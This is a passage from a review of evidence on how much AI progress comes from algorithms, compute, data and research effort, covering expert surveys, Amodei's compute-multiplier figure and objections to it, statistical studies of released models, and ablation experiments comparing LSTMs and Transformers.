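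Grace and colleagues thought the 2023 answers were similar enough across the five inputs to be evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. They also found many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question.

### What the medians mean

The five imagined changes differ in size. The first halves the number of researchers throughout the decade. In the computing question, the cost of computing falls about half as far on a log scale, which leaves hardware four times as expensive at the end of the decade as it really was. That question also covers only the price of computing, although developers increased their training compute partly by spending more. The algorithms question halves an output of research rather than an input to it. So the 2022 medians of 60% and 25% don't show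 that computing mattered more than twice as much as researchers.

In 2022 the median respondent estimated that AI progress would have been 50% lower if algorithms had improved half as much, but only 25% lower with half as many researchers. Both estimates can be right if half the researchers would still have made well over half of the discoveries. That is plausible when several people reach the same idea independently, as they did with backpropagation.

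The medians also give some evidence about how the inputs combine. If algorithms and training compute have grown equally on a log scale, halving the growth of one removes 25% of the total growth under the earlier formula A × T, and 50% under min(A, T)², where each input limits the other. The medians for algorithms and computing costs are closer to 50%. But a respondent who assumed that half the input means half the progress would also answer 50%, and the question on researcher effort gave that reasoning as an example.

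*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked experts how unlimited computing resources would affect the rate of progress, and 51.2% expected it to rise by 100% or more. This supports the view that a shortage of compute was holding the field back. The top answer had no upper limit, so the result doesn't show whether these experts expected progress to double or to become many times faster.

### Individual estimates

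In an early paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed developments that could speed up or slow down AI. They included more hardware, better algorithms and massive datasets among the accelerators, without dividing credit between them. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argued that a rigorous model should measure human effort as well as hardware, perhaps in quality-adjusted research years, and compare such measures with past progress.

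In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagined giving graduate students from 1990 a large budget and the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, but none of the AI research from the years between. He thought it "pretty plausible" that 20 good students could come close to the state of the art in three years. If he is right, a small group with the other inputs could quickly replace most of the field's research from those 27 years. The claim covers two established kinds of machine learning, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and nobody can test it directly.

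Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimated in 2026 that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. Whether this fits other estimates depends on what counts as an algorithm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses working rates of 4.5× a year for training compute and about 3× for the efficiency of training algorithms. On a log scale, those rates give algorithms 42% of the combined growth. The paper also considers another 3× a year from improvements made after training. Counting those improvements as algorithmic raises the share to 59%, just below Greenblatt's range.

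### Amodei's compute multipliers and the objection to them

In an essay in early 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the combined gain from what he calls "compute multipliers" was now "maybe ~4x/year". A 2020 paper from his team had put it at about 1.68× a year. His term is close to compute-equivalent gain, but he measures the saving in dollars of training cost. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2× and occasionally very large ones of about 10×.

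Steven Byrnes (2026) objected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this figure probably counts some hardware gains twice. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who acknowledges having no experience of training language models. In the first of his two examples, a company's training runs use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. When the company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilisation back to 60%.

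Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times faster, so they might report a 1.5× compute multiplier. The company's training runs can now use twice as much compute as they could before it added the chips. Multiplying that doubling by the engineers' 1.5× would overstate the gain in effective compute as threefold.

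In Byrnes's second example, a company buys chips that can calculate faster with less precise numbers, and its staff adapt the training method so that the model performs almost as well. The company might credit the 1.3× saving to algorithms, while an outsider who tracks chip performance per dollar would credit it to hardware.

Amodei's wording gives some support to this objection. He writes that new generations of hardware have the same effect as better methods, and that the older 1.68× figure leaves out "efficiency and hardware". The 4× figure may therefore include both better methods and better hardware, which would be reasonable for tracking the dollar cost of a given capability. But multiplying it by growth in training compute would then count the hardware gains twice, because that growth already reflects them.

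Byrnes also found the figure implausibly large, since 4× a year for seven years compounds to about 16,000×. Byrnes estimated that improvements to the core learning algorithm had contributed less than 10× since 2018, excluding the Transformer and one later correction to how developers balanced model size against data. Engineering savings are also limited, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

Commenters on the essay raised several objections:

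- Amodei was estimating the current rate, not the average over seven years, and growing research staffs or help from AI could have raised it. Byrnes replied that easier discoveries should have made earlier progress faster, and that three of the very large multipliers would already amount to 1,000×.
- Byrnes's estimate for the core algorithm relied on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that tested only a few improvements. One commenter listed many others, including an optimiser called Muon that alone might save about half the compute. A member of the Gundlach team replied that their study covered only the period up to mid-2023. Byrnes raised the estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5× to 10× after such comments.
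- Some readers had assumed that compute multipliers include better training data. Byrnes thought that Amodei's wording did not suggest this.

Another comment listed the utilisation that developers had reported for large training runs: 30% in a 2019 test on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. These figures support Byrnes's view that engineers work hard to keep utilisation steady as systems grow. They don't show whether Amodei counts that work as algorithmic progress, so the extent of any double counting is unknown.

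As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small language model that matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggested this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
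| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Engineering optimisations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The factors in the last three rows multiply to 100×, or about 1.9× a year, well below Amodei's 4×. But Byrnes chose the factors to show that the total was plausible and did not measure them separately. The comparison also concerns the cost of reproducing an old, small model, where improvements that depend on scale would count for less than they do at the frontier.

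### How far to trust these judgements

Amodei can see unpublished methods and internal tests that outside researchers can't, which is a good reason to take the 4× figure seriously. But outsiders can't check the figure or find out exactly what it includes. Anthropic also competes partly on the quality of its methods, which could incline Amodei, as its chief executive, to rate them highly.

Conference authors consistently ranked researcher effort at or near the bottom, so professional pride in research doesn't seem to have dominated their answers. They may be less reliable on computing costs, because a researcher's own experience of shortages can differ from what limits the field as a whole. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, surveyed US AI researchers about the resources and difficulties of their own projects and reported results contrary to popular narratives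 about access to compute.

Wording can change expert answers a lot. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task said in 17 years. Those who were asked for the probability by fixed years gave answers that implied an even chance in 34 years. Questions about how the past might have gone differently may be just as sensitive to wording.

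Forecasters have more practice at this kind of judgement, but their surveys have focused on the future. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, how AI might speed up AI research. Experts can be badly wrong on such questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasters can learn from such errors, but they can't check an estimate of how AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as many researchers.

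Estimates of shares can also be compatible with answers to the halving question that seem to contradict them. Suppose algorithms account for 70% of progress on a log scale, the middle of Greenblatt's range, and half as many researchers would still have produced 64% of the algorithmic progress. Halving the number of researchers would then have reduced total progress by about 25%, the same as the 2022 median. Someone could therefore believe both that algorithms mattered a great deal and that a large cut in the number of researchers would have slowed progress only modestly.

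## Statistical studies of published models

Researchers can also estimate the contribution of better methods from released models. Such a study needs each model's release date, training compute and a measure of its performance. If newer models match older ones with less compute, something other than compute must have improved. Most of these studies measure software progress, which includes better data. Unlike Amodei's 4× figure, these estimates can be checked, because most of the data are public.

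### The compute needed to match AlexNet

The simplest approach is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this at OpenAI for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They retrained well-known image networks from the following years, mostly from public code, and recorded the point in training when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute used up to that point by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

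By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as much computation. The compute requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have cut the cost of a calculation by a factor of 11.

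All the networks learned from ImageNet, so better data can't explain the saving. The 44× figure is therefore one of the few in this literature that measures algorithmic progress in the strict sense. But it depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much each training step changes a network, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

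The choice of performance target affects the estimate even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports that the estimated pace of progress could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods look unimportant. It might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which would make new methods appear to explain almost all of the progress.

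### A statistical model of image recognition

One way around this problem is to fit a formula to models at every level of performance. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that this in effect averages over many targets. But the method requires a lot of data, and the assumed formula is unlikely to be exactly right.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took this approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, using 124 networks tested on ImageNet. Leaving out random error, their formula is:

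accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × log(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + b₂ × log(number of training pictures)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data. Because the formula multiplies the two, a network with too little of either scores badly, however much it has of the other.

The ratio of a₁ to a₂ converts years of better methods into compute. The estimates were 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of progress was worth about as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. At that rate, compute requirements halve about every eight months. The study's main estimate is slightly slower, at nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The estimate of b₁ was too close to zero to show that newer methods needed fewer pictures.

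The researchers then used Shapley values to divide the predicted gain in accuracy between pairs of networks. The results varied widely:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises the study as attributing roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. That is a fair average, but the split depends on which networks one compares. The share attributed to algorithms is highest in comparisons where the number of training images did not grow, and lower once developers had moved to much larger datasets.

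### The augmented scaling law for language models

Ho and colleagues adapted this method to language models released between 2012 and 2023. They gathered more than 400 models and found the necessary information for about 231. To measure performance, they used how well each model predicted text from three standard collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They started from the scaling formula L = E + P/Nᵅ + Q/Dᵝ and let each parameter and each piece of text become more useful over time:

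L = E + P/(N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)))^α + Q/(D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)))^β

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, while E, P, Q and the exponents α and β are constants. Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The new terms g and h are the yearly growth in how much a model gets out of each parameter and each piece of text, respectively. If h is 0.7, a model published a year later needs half as much text to learn the same amount.

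Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If better software makes effective N grow at rate g and effective D at rate h, effective compute grows at rate g + h and doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years. If g + h is 1.04 per year, effective compute doubles every eight months, and the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.8 each year.

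The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by removing one model at a time from the data, fitting each version to the rest, and testing how well it predicted the removed model's loss. In their preferred version, P and Q differ between the text collections, while the growth rates and exponents do not. They generally left out E because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

In the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8× reduction per year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×. The preferred formula alone gives 6.1 months, with a much narrower interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, so much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which formula is right. Summaries can omit this uncertainty. For example, Bengio and colleagues quote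 a range of only 2–6× a year from a 2024 study.

As a check, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match two older models. It halved every 12 months for one and every 17 months for the other. Both halving times fall within the wide interval but are longer than the headline estimate.

The researchers also applied Shapley values to reductions in perplexity. The table includes the recurrent neural network (RNN), an older kind of language model, and the LSTM, an improved RNN.

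| Comparison | More parameters | More text | More learned from each piece of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Ho and colleagues conclude that 60–95% of the gains came from scaling up compute and 5–40% from algorithms. The compute share includes gains from more text as well as larger models, since both require more calculation. The algorithms share also includes gains from better-quality text. The result therefore does not separate the effects of compute, data and AI research.

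Software accounts for a smaller share of progress in comparisons between recent models. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is mainly because developers began to increase compute much faster around 2018. The estimated rate of software progress did not fall after that date, so a slowdown in research does not seem to explain the smaller share.

They also made a simpler calculation. Training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while their estimated rate of software progress implies a gain of about 22,000× over the same period. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. But no pair of models in their data shows a compute saving anywhere near 22,000×. That estimate assumes the same rate of progress for models of every size, which is doubtful if many improvements depend on scale.

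The researchers estimated that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), using a model that allowed Transformers to have a lower loss than other designs with the same inputs. This gain equals nearly two years of software progress at the average rate.

### Combining many benchmarks

Predicting text is only part of what people want from a language model, and most benchmarks are useful for just a few years before the best models score close to 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and another group of researchers joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

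score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model scores 50% when the two are equal. Because some models were tested on more than one benchmark, the method can compare an early model with a recent one even if they were never tested on the same one. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models.

Compute and software have improved together, so a simple regression can't easily separate their effects on capability. The researchers therefore looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Within a family, compute should explain nearly all the difference in capability.

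The study first estimated k in the earlier formula, S = k·log T + b, from three families of Meta's Llama models. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The study then calculated b for other models and found that b rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models. Together, these estimates imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

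The method is sensible, but three families of four models each are very little data. The first Llama family gives an estimate of 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Capability rose less steeply with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so the calculation attributes more of the field's progress to software. The researchers could not explain the difference. Their range, which also allows for statistical error, is 1× to 50×.

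Their other calculations, with broadly the same data, show how much depends on the method:

| How the researchers estimated the yearly saving | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Value of compute from three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Value of compute from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Compute used by later models of similar capability | 10× | 2–400× |

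The 2.7× figure is probably too low. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods, so fitting one line to all of them attributes some of the methods' effect to compute.

The best models improved by about 0.55 capability units a year, and the main estimate implies that software alone would have added about 0.3. By this rough calculation, software accounts for a little over half of the progress, a larger share than in the earlier study of language models. The two results are not directly comparable, because the newer study covers later years and includes some gains from post-training.

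### Progress at the frontier and the cost of catching up

A fall in compute requirements can mean either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the amount by which better software raises the best capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly, but to measure frontier progress they have to estimate what older methods would have achieved with modern amounts of compute, because usually nobody has run those methods at that scale.

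Catch-up may be faster because followers know that the capability is possible, may have read about the methods, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. A fast rate of catch-up is therefore better evidence of how soon groups with less compute will obtain a capability than of how soon the best models will improve.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates only catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher took scores from an index of ten benchmarks for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores, he found the first model to reach it and then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to these models gives the yearly reduction in compute. The weighted average across the scores was 57×, rounded to 60×, and the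 median was 16×. After considering other studies, Scher settled on 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But it reasons at length before it answers, so it generates far more words per question. The extra compute needed to run it therefore offsets some of the saving in training.

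The estimates for individual scores range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. Many of the lines pass through only a few models, which can be close together in time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. But the two models differed in compute because one company was more efficient than the other.

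A critic similarly objected that the 60× figure was mainly due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both models had a reputation for using huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a great improvement. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so much with choices that should have mattered little.

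Errors in the compute estimates are a more serious problem. The method always picks the model with the least compute, so an estimate that is much too low can determine the whole trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few mistaken entries. Scher corrected the entries that looked wrong, but smaller errors of the same kind would still push the result upwards.

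Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress in a single dataset. It contains 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score to log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), and fitted:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

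The period effect, which captures progress that all developers share, was 0.69 higher in the last of three periods than in the first. Dividing this by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives a compute saving of 7.5×, or roughly 3.5× a year between the midpoints of those periods. However, all of the increase came between the first and second periods, so the data don't show a steady yearly rate.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last:

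| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two companies | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement because GPT-4.5 did worse than the formula predicted from its compute. By another calculation, compute explains 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer model's.

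Below the frontier, the same data show rapid catch-up. The smallest amount of compute used to reach a score of 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Compute therefore appears to explain almost all progress among the best models, but better software appears to explain most of it among the models that reached an adequate score with the least compute.

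But the frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the model's size or the amount of data it was trained on, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimates, which imply that training took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure is hard to reconcile with what Bengio and colleagues wrote a year later, that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the model would no longer look so inefficient. Mertens and colleagues still found that compute mattered most at the frontier when they repeated their analysis without the website's estimates, but that version omits many of the frontier models whose progress it is meant to explain.

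### Differences between laboratories

Developers who publish models at the same time clearly don't all have equally good methods, although the augmented scaling law assumes they do. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and that DeepSeek got about twice as much as small developers. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom.

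Such differences would merely add noise if they were unrelated to how much compute or data each laboratory used. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that they probably are related, because companies decide how much to spend on training after seeing how well their methods work.

Whitfill simplifies the formula of Ho and colleagues by keeping only the term for training text and taking logarithms:

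ln L = ln Q − β ln D − βh(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here ε is a laboratory's advantage over others at the same date. Researchers can't observe it, so they fit the equation without it. They estimate β from how loss falls as D grows and βh from how loss falls over time, then divide βh by β to get h, the rate of progress.

The bias can go either way:

- Suppose that laboratories with better methods also use more text. The fit then credits the text with some of the effect of the methods, so β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low.
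- Suppose instead that a company with better methods can lead the market with a modest amount of text, while its rivals use huge amounts to keep up. More text then appears to help less than it really does, so β comes out too low and the rate of progress too high.

To gauge the possible effect, Whitfill ran simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden advantage and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, since they depend on how much laboratories differ.

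Some evidence supports the second case. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. If this bias caused the whole gap, their growth rate would be about nine times too high on a log scale, and the corrected rate would be about 1.13× a year instead of 3×.

The ninefold figure is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill calls the argument behind it a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. They also left E out of the formula, which flattens the fitted curve and so lowers β even if laboratories don't differ. Leaving E out would also lower the estimate of βh, so the ratio between the two exponents might change little. Ho and colleagues found that including E made little difference to their doubling times. Even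 so, Ho described the objection as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in the 2026 review for Epoch AI.

The newer studies avoid parts of the problem. Comparing Llama models within a family holds the recipe fixed, so hidden differences between laboratories can't distort the estimated value of compute. However, the estimate may not apply to other developers. Mertens and colleagues use developer effects to remove lasting differences between companies, but these don't help if a company saves its largest training runs for its best methods. As remedies, Whitfill prefers controlled experiments, or an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing their methods.

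### Unknown compute and missing post-training

Statistical studies tend to have the least data on the most important models, because leading companies often keep their training compute secret. Researchers either leave those models out or rely on outside estimates. Leaving them out can make estimated catch-up rates too high or too low. If an omitted model was the first to reach some score, the recorded trend starts too late and with the wrong amount of compute.

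Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training. Studies that use benchmark scores capture some of its benefits, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining, so they can credit software with gains that required extra compute in post-training or in answering questions. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for this reason. When they put those models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

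Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, partly avoid the difficulty by asking the narrower question of what score developers can reach with a given pretraining budget and the post-training methods of the day. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the upper edge of the scores at each budget. With 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, they estimated an attainable score of 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Repeating this over time would show whether the upper edge rises at a fixed pretraining budget, but not whether better post-training methods or more post-training compute raised it.

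Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train specifically for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported with ones they had not. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the reported ones. This difference is small compared with a yearly gain of 0.55 and could be due to chance.

### From yearly rates to shares of progress

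The estimates in the table use different measures of performance, and some of them include gains from post-training while others don't.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
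| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks, frontier models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgement in 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |

Ho's 2026 figure is meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho reached it by judgement and admits that it might change from day to day. The main argument for a rate of at least several-fold a year is that different methods all support it. Individual comparisons also support it. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with about the same training compute, which suggests a rate of 2–5× a year.

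The studies are not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Ho worked on three of the six estimates in the table, and Scher's catch-up analysis uses Epoch AI's compute figures. Several of the methods also assume that improvement depends only on the date. Still, the estimates would have to be far off for the rate for language models to be zero, since direct comparisons like the one with GPT-3 don't need a fitted formula.

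Across Ho's range, software's share of the credit varies widely. With training compute growing fivefold a year, software accounts for 30% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale if it improves 2× a year, 59% at 10× and 71% at 50×. This calculation assumes that software would have improved just as fast if training compute had stayed the same. That would be wrong if much of the measured improvement came from using scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs.

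## Experiments that remove one improvement at a time

Released models differ in many ways, so statistics alone can't easily show whether developers kept finding better methods or getting more out of a few old ones. Experiments can separate these explanations because the researcher decides what changes. In an ablation, researchers remove one component, retrain the model with everything else unchanged, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. In a scaling experiment, they train each design at several sizes and compare the scaling curves.

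Both methods avoid the selection problem that Whitfill described, because no company chooses its budget according to how good its methods are. Scaling experiments can also check an assumption behind the statistical studies. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better software brings the same gain at every training budget. Testing this requires comparing old and new methods at several fixed budgets, which the paper leaves for future work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. Their main drawback is cost, which has limited the published experiments to very small models.

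### Removing parts of a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They trained an up-to-date Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters on web text, then swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. For each version they tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

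| Newer component | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Determines how strongly each unit responds | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each word stands | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps signals within a stable range | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Does the same with a simpler calculation | 1.09× |
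| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the learning rate during training | Less than 1.05× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the gains overlapped. The researchers built a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the gain would be 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

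Taking one modern component out of a design that was built around it can exaggerate that component's value. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Multiplying gains from separate papers may therefore overestimate total progress. The combined figures are themselves uncertain. They come from curves fitted to many runs, and using individual training runs would have given 2.7× instead of 1.33×, and 5.9× instead of 7.9×.

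### The growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers

The small gains leave most of the 22,000× unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. They trained Transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same web text, in passages of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule 6 × N × D. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

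For each design, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute, using runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

L − 1.9 = A × T⁻ᵃ

L is the loss, T is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. A and a are constants, and the loss falls faster with compute when a is larger. The value of a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

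The difference between 0.093 and 0.067 has a large effect. To match a Transformer that uses compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as T^0.39, so each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4.

The compute gap between the LSTM and the Transformer widens as the target loss gets lower. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the unavoidable minimum, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a gap of about 77 times. The retro and modern Transformers, by contrast, have nearly the same scaling exponent, so the changes made after 2017 seem to give roughly the same gain at every scale. The choice of optimiser also had little effect on the exponent.

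A statistical study that assumes equal gains at every scale would count this widening gap as continuing software progress, even if developers had invented nothing after the Transformer.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers split compute between larger models and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers whose loss formula Ho and colleagues later adapted found that developers should increase both at about the same rate, or roughly tenfold each in this example. Their approach is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained with it.

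Later researchers traced the error in the first rule to how the 2020 experiments were run. The experiments used small models, left some parameters out of the count of model size, and fixed the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, which didn't suit every run.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction rather than training models to measure it. They assumed the 2022 formula was right and worked out the loss a developer would get by following each rule. The older rule works well near the scale at which Kaplan's team tested it, but increasingly badly at larger scales. The calculated gain from switching is about 1.2× for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. These figures describe what happened only if developers followed the older rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

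Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the size of training runs also explains why the correction took two years. The mistake made little difference until runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

### The extrapolated total

To compare their results with the 22,000× estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. They also included a 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models, taken from other papers. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, so it can have many more parameters without much more computation.

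| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All changes treated as scale-independent | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |
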